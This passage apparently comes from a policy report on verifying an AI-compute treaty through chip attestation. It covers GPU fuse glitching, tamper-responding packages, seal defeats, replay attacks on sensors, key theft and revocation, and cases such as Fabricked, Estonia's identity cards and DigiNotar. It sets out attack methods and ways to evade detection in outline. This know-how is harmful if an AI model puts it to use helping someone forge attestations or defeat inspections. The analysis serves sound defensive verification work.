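Two results on other chips suggest that a well-equipped laboratory might still extract the keys. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues in Berlin disturbed the power supply of AMD's security processor and recovered the secrets used to derive its attestation keys. In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced that several entrants in a public contest had succeeded in extracting a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. One of them, the security company IOActive, recovered data from the chip's permanent memory by imaging it with an ion beam. This shows that permanent memory can be readable, but the RP2350 costs about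 a dollar and uses a much older manufacturing process than the H100, so NVIDIA's may not be.

The lack of a published key extraction from a GPU is weak evidence that the keys are safe. Few academics can afford to ruin a series of $30,000 chips, and an intelligence agency that had recovered a key would have strong reason to keep that secret.

### The mining card with rewritten fuses

In 2026 a researcher known as Kate reported that she had rewritten fuses that NVIDIA had locked at the factory on one of its older chips. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* explains that the chip's card, sold from 2021 for cryptocurrency mining, contains the same silicon as the A100, an NVIDIA AI chip from 2020, but with much of it disabled. Kate disturbed the power supply during start-up, which made the locked fuses writable and let her turn the disabled parts back on.

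After a voltage glitching hack, an 8-gigabyte Nvidia cryptomining card had up to 80 gigabytes of memory. The number of working processing units rose from 70 to between 120 and 126, compared with 108 on a normal A100. In one test of ordinary arithmetic, the card ran about 1.2 times as fast as an A100. Of ten cards, nine had all 80 gigabytes working and one had 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*.

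Tom's Hardware says the best card works with its full set of features, but TechRadar says the fast links between GPUs do not fully work and that several data-centre features remain untested. The links matter because training a large model takes many GPUs working together.

Kate changed settings on a chip that predates Hopper, the generation in which NVIDIA introduced confidential computing. The report does not show that anyone can read a secret key or that newer chips have the same flaw. It is still relevant because an attacker who can alter a chip's permanent settings might reopen a test connection that the factory had closed, and cryptographers have known since the 1990s that deliberately induced faults can reveal keys. The H100's attestation report covers the fuses that control debugging, so a change to them should be visible if the code that takes the measurements is intact.

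For an agreement that limits computing power, the more direct lesson is that a card's model name can understate its capacity. A verifier relying on model names would count 70 processing units on a card that was running 120. Unlocking a card takes 1 to 48 hours, so a state with 100 sets of equipment could convert 10,000 cards in 4 to 200 days. Earlier in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* described a software-only method that needs no soldering but unlocks less. Inspectors should therefore measure what a sample of chips can do instead of relying on the product sheet.

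Kate told NVIDIA before she published, and TechRadar found no public comment from the company. She argues that blowing a fuse should only add restrictions to a chip, but on this one it could also remove them. Two states designing a security processor together could adopt her rule and check every fuse against it.

### Packages that erase their secrets

If the silicon can't reliably keep its secrets from an owner with a laboratory, the package has to help protect them. A tamper-responding package, such as flexHEG's proposed enclosure, uses sensors to detect an intrusion and then destroys its own secrets. Tamper-evident packaging can't protect secrets this way because it only shows the damage afterwards.

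The usual design wraps the circuit in a flexible sheet printed with fine, winding wires. A battery-powered monitoring circuit constantly checks the wires and erases the key if someone cuts or bridges one. The key is stored in memory that loses its contents without power. Cold can preserve those contents for a while, so good designs also erase the key when the temperature falls too far.

The package must keep its battery working for years, including months in a warehouse. It must also avoid false alarms, since each one leaves the prover with a device that can no longer report. And it must let heat escape. The security cards that banks use draw a few tens of watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Wrapping a small security processor beside the GPU is far easier than wrapping the GPU itself.

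Some engineers think erasing a key is not enough. A talk at Security BSides Las Vegas (2025) argued for physically destroying the hardware instead, and demonstrated a small detonator inside a GPU's heat sink. Destruction would also remove model weights and anything else left in the chip. But a false alarm would then mean replacing $30,000 of hardware instead of a key. Few governments would want thousands of detonators in their data centres, particularly if a rival had helped design them.

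### What the highest certification level tests

FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic devices, defines four levels of security. In outline, these are its physical requirements for a device in its own enclosure:

| Level | Physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as a seal or coating |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover |
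| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage, temperature and induced faults |

Accredited laboratories test samples and documents against these requirements, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificates. Level 4 is demanding, and few products pass it. But the laboratory checks a list of requirements within a commercial budget, while a state might spend two years and use 500 samples looking for a new attack.

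The certificate may also cover only part of a device, as it did with the IBM 4758, a card that banks used to protect customers' PINs. In 1998 the card became the first device to reach the top level under an earlier version of the standard. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at Cambridge University, used a flaw in IBM's banking software to extract keys from it without touching the enclosure. The certificate covered the hardware and its lowest layers of code, but not that software. A treaty device would need certification for everything that can use the key.

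A rival state also has reason to doubt the certificate because it comes from two allied governments. China has its own four-level standard for cryptographic devices, and the United States would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese certificate. The written requirements are more useful to both states than the certificates, because each state could test the same package against them in its own laboratory and then try attacks they don't cover.

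### Enclosures that supply their own key

A battery is a weak point, and so is a key kept in memory while the device is off. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues in Germany presented an enclosure that needs neither. The whole package serves as a physically unclonable function. Conductors in the wrapping form many tiny capacitors, whose exact values depend on small manufacturing variations. Each time the device starts, it measures these values and computes its key from them.

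Drilling through the wrapping permanently changes some of those values, so the device can no longer compute the key. The designers have to distinguish this change from harmless ones. Suppose, for example, that the capacitors in a wrapping differ from one another by up to 100 units, that temperature shifts each by 2, and that a drill hole shifts nearby capacitors by 20. If the device rounds each measurement to steps of about 10 and corrects the few that fall near a boundary, warm weather leaves the key unchanged but a hole destroys it. A very small hole might shift a value by only 3 units, which error correction would remove along with the noise. The German team aimed to detect holes a few tenths of a millimetre wide.

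This design protects a device in storage or transport, because there is no key to steal then. While the device runs, the key exists in its circuits, so the enclosure must keep measuring itself and erase the key if a measurement changes suddenly. Like any other PUF, it must also keep its raw measurements secret from the day it is made.

### Monitoring an enclosure with radio waves

Wrapping a whole server is impractical, but radio waves can detect tampering inside one. In 2022 Paul Staat, Johannes Tobisch and colleagues placed antennas inside a running server. Signals between the antennas bounce off the surfaces inside the case, so moving or inserting an object changes what the receiver measures. The system reliably detected a needle 0.3 millimetres thick once it was about a centimetre inside the case. It could also detect a needle as thin as a hair, but not in every position.

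An alarm is useful only if it reaches the verifier or erases a key without needing the prover's permission. Otherwise, the prover could record an hour of normal measurements and replay them while it tampered with the hardware. In 2023, Tobisch and colleagues addressed this replay attack for rooms that might store nuclear warheads by adding movable mirrors. Inspectors first record the room's response to many random arrangements of the mirrors. Later, they remotely specify some of those arrangements, and the host must return the matching measurements.

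As with the strong PUFs that machine learning defeated, the host could collect its own measurements and train a model to predict the responses. Mirrors move slowly, though, which limits how quickly the host can gather examples. A data centre would be harder to monitor than a warhead store, because technicians replace parts every day. Each repair would change the response, and inspectors would have to return to record the new one, so the method suits a locked cabinet of network taps better than a hall of GPUs.

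### How seals have performed

Seals are cheaper than any of this, and arms control has relied on them for decades, but their record against skilled opponents is poor. In 1997 Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia, of Los Alamos, reported that their team had examined 94 types of seal, many in wide use for important purposes, and had found quick, low-tech ways to defeat them all. They defined defeating a seal as opening it and then restoring or replacing it so that the usual inspection finds nothing.

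The team had time to practise and chose the methods that worked, so the result does not mean that every attempt on a real seal would succeed. Johnston also argued that cheap changes would greatly improve many seals, and that inspectors did better after being shown what an attack looked like. A verifier should therefore fund attacks on its own seals and use the results to train its inspectors.

The better seals carry a random feature that is hard to reproduce. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used a metal cap with unique marks on its inner surface. Inspectors replace the cap on a visit and send the old one for comparison with earlier photographs. For the START arms treaty, American engineers developed a clear adhesive full of reflective particles that glint in a different pattern from each angle. A similar patch over an enclosure's screws would cost little.

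Even a perfect seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If inspectors visit a site every six months, a prover could open an enclosure the day after they leave, copy the key, and forge reports for most of the six months. A tamper-responding package closes this gap by erasing the key before the prover can use it. Using both makes sense because an intruder who disables the package's sensors may still damage the seal.

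### Trusting a package that someone else made

A package that keeps the prover out also stops inspectors from looking inside. Opening one to check for a hidden switch that disarms the sensors erases the key and stops the device from working. Inspectors must therefore get most of their evidence before the package is sealed and from samples. A verifier could take the following steps with a package that another party made.

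1. Its engineers read the whole design, including the sensors, the battery circuit and the part that erases the key.
2. It picks finished packages at random and has its own laboratory attack them for as long as it likes. It can also pay outsiders for successful attacks.
3. Its inspectors test and certify the security processor, then watch workers seal it into an enclosure.
4. They photograph or measure a random feature of the package and keep the record at home.
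5. On later visits they compare the feature with the record, exchange some packages for new ones, and dismantle the old ones at home.
6. The prover has to return every package that stops working.

Without the sixth rule, a prover could hide its failed attempts among ordinary faults. Suppose it holds 10,000 packages and can open one successfully four times in five. To steal 100 keys, it would have to open 125 packages on average, and 25 would erase themselves. If 0.5 per cent of packages fail by accident each year, the verifier would expect about 50 failures but see 75 if the thefts all took place in one year. Chance variation is around 7, so a rise of 25 would be suspicious. If the prover spread the thefts over five years, it would add only five failures a year, which the verifier could not distinguish from chance. Inspectors who examined every failed package might find the drill holes.

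The prover should also have few opportunities to practise attacking the package. A state could buy any number of commercial security cards and destroy them in private as practice. The parties could restrict sales of the treaty package and account for every spare, but anyone can build copies from a published design. Publishing the design is still the better choice, because outside researchers can also practise attacking it, and the verifier needs to learn of a successful attack before it has relied on the package for years.

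The verifier would have the strongest assurance if it made the package itself. The prover would then want to dismantle a random sample of the packages, as it would with network taps.

### A signature from whoever has custody

Cloud companies respond to physical attacks differently, by stating who controls the building. The Ritual essay separates this custody claim from isolating a program and measuring it, which processors can already do. An ordinary Intel report shows that the processor is genuine, but not where it is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the essay points out that its author could run that firmware in his basement and produce a report identical to one from a Google data centre.

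Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let a verifier check who controls a machine. Each Intel report contains an identifier for the platform that produced it. The operator signs a statement that it controls the platform with that identifier, and the verifier checks the signature alongside the report. A key stolen from a machine in someone's basement would then be of little use, because no recognised operator would have endorsed that machine. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, participation was optional, and AMD had announced no equivalent. The endorsement also covers only the Intel platform, so it does not help establish the identity of a GPU beside it.

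The blockchain networks had already reached a similar conclusion. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either had other controls on who could join or added them. None said it would remain open to anyone with a valid attestation report.

Under a treaty, the custodian of the processor is the prover, the party with the strongest motive to attack it. The custodian's signature would show the verifier that the prover holds the processor, but it would be no evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

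Signing does have some value as a commitment, because a prover that signs for 1,250 servers has given the verifier a list that inspectors can compare with the machines in the building. If a server on the list turns up at a secret site, the prover can't claim that it belonged to someone else. The treaty would need a rule about resets, because resetting an Intel platform gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. Without such a rule, the prover could present one machine as two at different times, or claim that a missing machine had merely been reset.

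Someone other than the prover could sign instead. Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls specific hardware. Only this basic tier is operating, and according to the essay, checking processors one at a time is unlikely to work at scale. A treaty inspectorate would have more staff and a legal right of entry. However, its signature would cover only the day of the visit, and an attack like TEE.fail takes minutes. To endorse a machine for the months between visits, inspectors would need a guard in the room or a package they had reason to believe the prover could not open.

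## Can trust be restored after a key is compromised?

A prover may need only minutes with a server to steal a signing key, and an agreement may have to last decades, so the two states should expect some keys to leak. Their options afterwards depend on the kind of failure. If one chip's key leaks, the thief can impersonate that chip. A flaw in a firmware version can let an operator forge reports from every chip that runs it. A flaw in permanent hardware affects every chip of a model, sometimes regardless of its firmware. A thief with a certificate authority's key can certify chips that don't exist.

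After any of these compromises, the verifier has to discover the problem, revoke what it can no longer accept, have the chips repaired and issued new keys, and decide what to do about the reports it has already accepted.

### One stolen device key

TEE.fail, the 2025 attack on server memory, included a bot that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations. Intel added the key to its revocation lists. Its SGX and TDX services team asked verifiers on Intel's forum to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. The checking program supplied with the bot used an older saved list, so it kept accepting the forgeries.

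Intel could act quickly because the researchers had announced what they were doing. A secret theft is much harder to detect, because a copied key makes the same signatures as the original and the chip continues to work. Numbering the chip's reports would expose a thief who was working against the chip's owner, since the verifier would see two different reports with the same number. But under a treaty the prover owns the chip and may also be the thief. In that case, it could stop the chip from reporting and use the copied key on a laptop to continue the numbering.

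If the prover uses a stolen key sparingly, inspectors may therefore never discover the theft. Suppose the prover has 100,000 declared chips and has copied the keys of 100. It moves those 100 to a secret site, and a server signs reports in their place. If inspectors visit 500 random chips a month, they have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one missing in the first month and a 95 per cent chance within six months. If the prover moves the chips for only one week a year, the inspectors make about 115 checks in that week, and their chance of finding one missing falls to 11 per cent. If the prover leaves the chips in place and uses the stolen keys only to sign false measurements, counting chips will never reveal the theft, because none are missing.

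The theft may also happen long before anyone uses the key. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, that someone could attack a processor months or years before it is installed, for example before selling it second-hand. Replacing keys on a schedule limits the damage even if nobody learns of the theft. If every chip gets a new key once a year, a stolen key is useful for at most a year.

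Revoking a key protects the verifier only from reports signed afterward. A nonce can't show whether the chip or a thief signed an earlier report. Suppose inspectors enrolled a key on 1 January 2027 and learned on 1 September 2028 that it had leaked. Unless they can date the theft, 20 months of reports are in doubt. Power readings or hashes from network taps might confirm some of those reports, so a verifier should keep such records even while attestation appears to be working.

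### How a patched chip proves that it is patched

AMD's early protected virtual machines relied on one fixed key per chip. An operator could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports that appeared to come from the latest version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how AMD tried to prevent this with versioned keys.

Each firmware release has a security version number, *v*, from 0 to 255. The chip starts from a root secret, *s*₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

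*s*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵥ)

The permanent start-up code stops hashing at the installed firmware's version number, derives that version's signing secret, and locks the root secret away. Suppose version 28 has a flaw that exposes *s*₂₈. A thief can hash *s*₂₈ to get *s*₂₇ and every earlier secret, but cannot reverse the hash to get *s*₂₉. Once AMD releases version 29 with a fix, a patched chip signs with a key that the thief doesn't have. An operator who stays on version 28 can't pass as patched by editing the version number in the report, because the signature would be wrong. The real processor repeats the process for three layers of updatable code, each with its own version number.

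This system was used in 2026 to respond to a flaw called Fabricked. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious host could interfere with how AMD's server processors set up their memory protection and then forge attestation reports. The attack needed no physical access, and Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeded every time.

The three researchers from ETH Zurich reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 14 April 2026. The advisory lists the lowest firmware version that contains the fix, such as 5 for the newest server line. If a verifier rejects anything lower, nobody has to ask the operator whether it installed the update.

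The repair took about four months from the first warning, and the flaw then stayed secret for another four. No verifier could have demanded the fix before it existed, and most would not have known to demand it until the flaw became public. Nobody can tell which earlier reports, if any, were forgeries. For a treaty, the main benefit of versioned keys is therefore a clear date from which each chip's reports are credible again.

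### The year that Intel allows for updates

Intel's equivalent is called Trusted Computing Base Recovery. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The key that certifies a server's attestation key is unique to the platform and its security version, according to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*. When Intel fixes a flaw, it issues new certificates and new reference data, and a server that lacks the fix shows up as out of date.

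The verifier has to use the new data, however. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the timetable for three recent recoveries:

| Recovery | New data available on request | New data supplied by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier that keeps the default settings always uses data about a year old. Because Intel began three recoveries in nine months, a prover could follow the rules and still run servers with publicly known flaws almost all the time.

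Intel allows the delay because declaring servers out of date immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) reports that the delay grew from at most six weeks to six months, then to 12 months for the recovery of November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, a security company that sells attestation products. He adds that, until April 2025, a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate couldn't tell which edition of the data it had received, so a host could supply the older one. Intel now signs a list of edition numbers, and a verifier can require the latest edition.

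Two states could agree on a much shorter period for installing updates, perhaps 60 days. They would also need to settle what happens if an update fails or slows the machines, because a data centre that delays for good reasons looks the same as one that is deliberately leaving a vulnerability unpatched.

A vendor that uses versioned keys may also be able to compute a chip's keys itself. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and firmware version. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) has a section on fetching certificates for new versions in advance. To certify a key that a chip has not yet derived, AMD presumably has to compute that key from a copy of the chip's secret or something equivalent. A jointly designed chip could avoid this by certifying each new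 key itself, as NVIDIA's BlueField-3 does, but only if firmware can't access the device key that signs the certificate.

### When the flaw is in the permanent hardware

Flaws in permanent hardware can sometimes be repaired. Google researchers found that the code AMD processors use to check updates to their built-in instructions could accept malicious updates. That code is in read-only memory, but in December 2024 AMD released updates that block the attack on most of its server processors. A customer can confirm from the attestation report that the fix is in place.

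An update cannot replace the root secret. Intel states that most of the trusted computing base can change, but not the processor's circuitry or the fuses that hold its keys. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from a Milan processor, the model with which AMD introduced versioned keys. Anyone with *s*₂₅₅ can compute the key for every version, including unreleased ones. A Milan server without the Fabricked fix could then sign as if it had the fix.

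AMD and researchers Shen and Qin disagree about how serious this is. The attack begins with an older flaw, which AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes as a legacy problem that was fixed in 2021 and cannot occur on later firmware. In April 2026 AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert saw no need for further action. This is reassuring if the operator keeps the firmware up to date, but Shen and Qin assume an operator who reinstalls the old firmware, and versioned keys exist to protect customers from such an operator. A treaty verifier should make the same assumption and give little weight to the version number in a Milan report.

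Intel gave a similar answer when Mark Ermolov read a root provisioning key from one of its processors. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, the company said that the chip was a discontinued low-cost model, that Ermolov had physical access, and that he had used flaws for which patches had been available since 2017. Current servers may well be unaffected, but a prover has physical access and can leave patches uninstalled.

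If a chip model's root secrets are exposed, the verifier can reject every chip of that model or monitor those chips by other means. Replacing 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. That cost creates pressure to keep accepting the old chips, so the states should decide beforehand what evidence would disqualify a chip model.

### Estonia's identity cards

The largest well-documented recovery from a flaw of this kind involved chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer. In early 2017 Matúš Nemec, Marek Sýs and three colleagues told the company that its chips generated weak RSA keys. RSA is an older signature method whose security depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. They explained the flaw in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). Infineon's software chose each prime, *p*, in the form:

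*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*)

The number *M* is public and the same for all keys of a given length, so only *k* and *a* are secret, and both are small enough to find with the right mathematical method. The team estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with these chips, and people used the cards to sign contracts and vote. The government learned of the problem at the end of August 2017 and announced it within a week. It suspended the affected certificates on 3 November, and people could renew them until 31 March 2018. They renewed almost 500,000 cards, most of them from home. The same chips generated the new keys but switched to elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect.

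The recovery took seven months with a cooperative population and a working chip, and two things made it easier. The weak public keys had a recognisable mathematical pattern, so anyone could check in a fraction of a second whether a key was weak, whereas extracting a key leaves no such pattern. The cards also held separate management keys that let the issuer load new certificates. An AI chip with only one identity secret would have no separate key for this.

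### When an authority loses its key

Once an authority's key is stolen, a verifier can no longer tell the authority's certificates from the thief's. Dates don't help, because the thief can write any date on a forged certificate. The stolen key does not reveal any device's private key.

Forged certificates can go undetected even after the authority discovers the intrusion. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar forged certificates for Google. DigiNotar noticed the attack on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed some and told nobody. The public learned of the attack only at the end of August, after a user in Iran saw a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely, and it was bankrupt within a month. Because the Dutch government also used DigiNotar's certificates, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a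 week so that public services could switch.

An agreement on AI chips could face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose one intermediate authority has certified 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server. Twenty teams of inspectors work eight hours a day, and each team takes 30 minutes to re-enrol the chips in one server. Suppose also that each chip sits idle until its turn comes, and that its time is worth $2 an hour.

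| | One device revoked | Intermediate authority revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that fail the check | 1 | 100,000 |
| Servers to visit | 1 | 12,500 |
| Inspection time | 30 minutes | 39 days |
| Lost computing | $336, if inspectors come after a week | About $94 million |

Leaving the authority in place would take less work, but the thief could then add any number of chips that don't exist. Spreading the certificates over 20 authorities would limit each revocation to 5,000 chips and two days of visits. AMD divides its certificates among far fewer authorities. The IETF page describes one intermediate certificate for a whole product family, and AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) gives each product its own root. Revoking one of these certificates would disable every chip of one model but leave other models unaffected.

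The verifier's own list of device keys is a better remedy. If the verifier recorded all 100,000 keys before the theft, it can keep accepting them and reject all others while it waits for the authority to issue new certificates. The visits in the table would then be unnecessary. A public log would work the same way for certificates logged before the theft, if the verifier can establish when the theft took place.

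### Leaked Android keys

Google learned from Android phones that revoking a key can do a lot of damage when devices can't replace it. Since 2017, these phones have been able to attest to their hardware and software with a factory-installed key. Google's rules allowed manufacturers to put the same key in 100,000 phones so that it would not identify any one user. When such a key leaked, people used it to make modified phones look unmodified. Google could revoke the key, but then every unmodified phone with that key failed attestation too.

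Max Bires of Google announced a replacement in *Upgrading Android Attestation* (2022). Each phone generates its own device key, and the factory sends only the public half to Google. The phone later generates separate attestation keys, signs a request with its device key, and receives short-lived certificates over the internet. If an attestation key leaks, the phone can obtain another without returning to the factory. The system was optional for phones launched with Android 12 and mandatory for those launched with Android 13, about five years after the first version. Older phones could not use it because their factories had never recorded a device key for them.

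This is a good model for replacing attestation keys on AI chips, but it still depends on the factory's list, and a thief with the device key can also request certificates.

### Tying a new key to the same chip

A replacement key is useful only if the verifier knows which chip holds it. Having the chip sign its new public key with the old private key doesn't prove this if the prover has copied the old key, because the prover can then generate the new key on a laptop, sign it, and have the verifier certify the laptop. How to authenticate the new key safely depends on which secrets the thief doesn't have.

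| What the thief has | What can vouch for the new key | Do inspectors have to be present? |
|---|---|---|
| An attestation key | The device key | No |
| The secret for an old firmware version | The key for the patched version | No |
| The device key or root secret | Physical identification of the chip | Yes |
| An authority's key | The verifier's list of device keys | Only if it has no such list |

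If inspectors have to be present, they must recognise the chip without relying on anything it signs. They could compare a random surface feature with a photograph from the first enrolment, or check that the seal on its enclosure is unbroken. They would then isolate the chip from all other machines and let it generate a new key, partly from secret numbers they supply.

Many chips have nowhere safe to store a new key. An H100's identity key is in fuses that can't be reset. If a chip encrypts its new key with a root secret that the thief already knows, the thief can decrypt it after reading the stored file. Designers of a joint security processor could include spare fuses for a second identity, though someone who read the first set could probably read the second.

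Re-enrolment also leaves the original weakness in place. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* presents a factory reset, which gives an Intel platform a new identifier, as a way to recover from TEE.fail. But the server still encrypts its memory the same way after the reset, so the prover could steal the new key in another 15 minutes. Elod asked Intel whether re-provisioning combined with an audit and a physical lock would be enough, but had received no reply by late November 2025. For a treaty, the answer depends on the lock, because renewing a key achieves very little unless inspectors also secure the machine.

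### Revocation as a weapon

Any state can stop trusting a chip's attestations at any time. But it would be dangerous for the agreement to treat a failed attestation as evidence of cheating, because whoever controls revocation could create that evidence by revoking a chip's key.

The United States could, for example, order NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of 100,000 GPUs in China. None of their attestation reports would then pass verification, even though the operators had changed nothing. A less conspicuous method would be to raise the minimum firmware version while export rules stopped the update from reaching China. Western certificate authorities have already withdrawn service for political reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some revoked the website certificates of sanctioned Russian banks and others declined to renew them. Russia set up a national authority in response, but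 the main Western browsers did not accept its certificates.

Ordinary business decisions could have a similar effect. When a processor's standard servicing period ends, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. Intel warns that once the processor reaches the end of its servicing life, its current data will no longer lead to any positive attestation result from the next recovery onward. AMD (2024) marked some flaws in older server processors "No fix planned". A state with a large stock of ageing chips could lose its means of proving compliance because a foreign company had retired a product.

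A government can also abuse its power by not revoking a certificate. If the prover's intelligence service has copied a vendor's key, and the vendor answers to the same government, officials have a strong reason to keep that key's certificate valid.

Both abuses would be less useful if the agreement treated doubt about a chip separately from a finding of guilt. Either state could suspend a chip, which would lead to an inspection within a fixed time instead of an accusation. The suspension would lapse if the inspectors found nothing. To prevent one side from halting its rival's data centres, the agreement could limit each state to suspending 1 per cent of the other's chips at a time and require a third party's consent for anything larger, including the revocation of an authority. The vendor's revocation list would then serve as a warning to investigate, and the states' joint list would determine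 which revocations counted under the agreement. The agreement should also require whoever signs firmware to deliver security updates to both sides on the same day.

Some revocations need no political judgement. TEE.fail forged a report containing nonsensical measurements that a properly working chip would not sign, so the report proves to any reader that the signing process has failed. The agreement could make suspension automatic in such cases. It would also have to require the prover to switch off suspended chips or let inspectors watch them. Otherwise, a prover could leak its own keys to remove chips from supervision.

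Secret intelligence is harder to use. A state that learns from a spy that its rival has copied certain keys may say nothing, because revoking those keys would show that it knew and might expose the spy. The states could allow for this by letting each demand a set number of re-enrolments a year without giving a reason. With a quota of 2,000 chips, a state could hide the 50 it suspects among 1,950 chosen at random.
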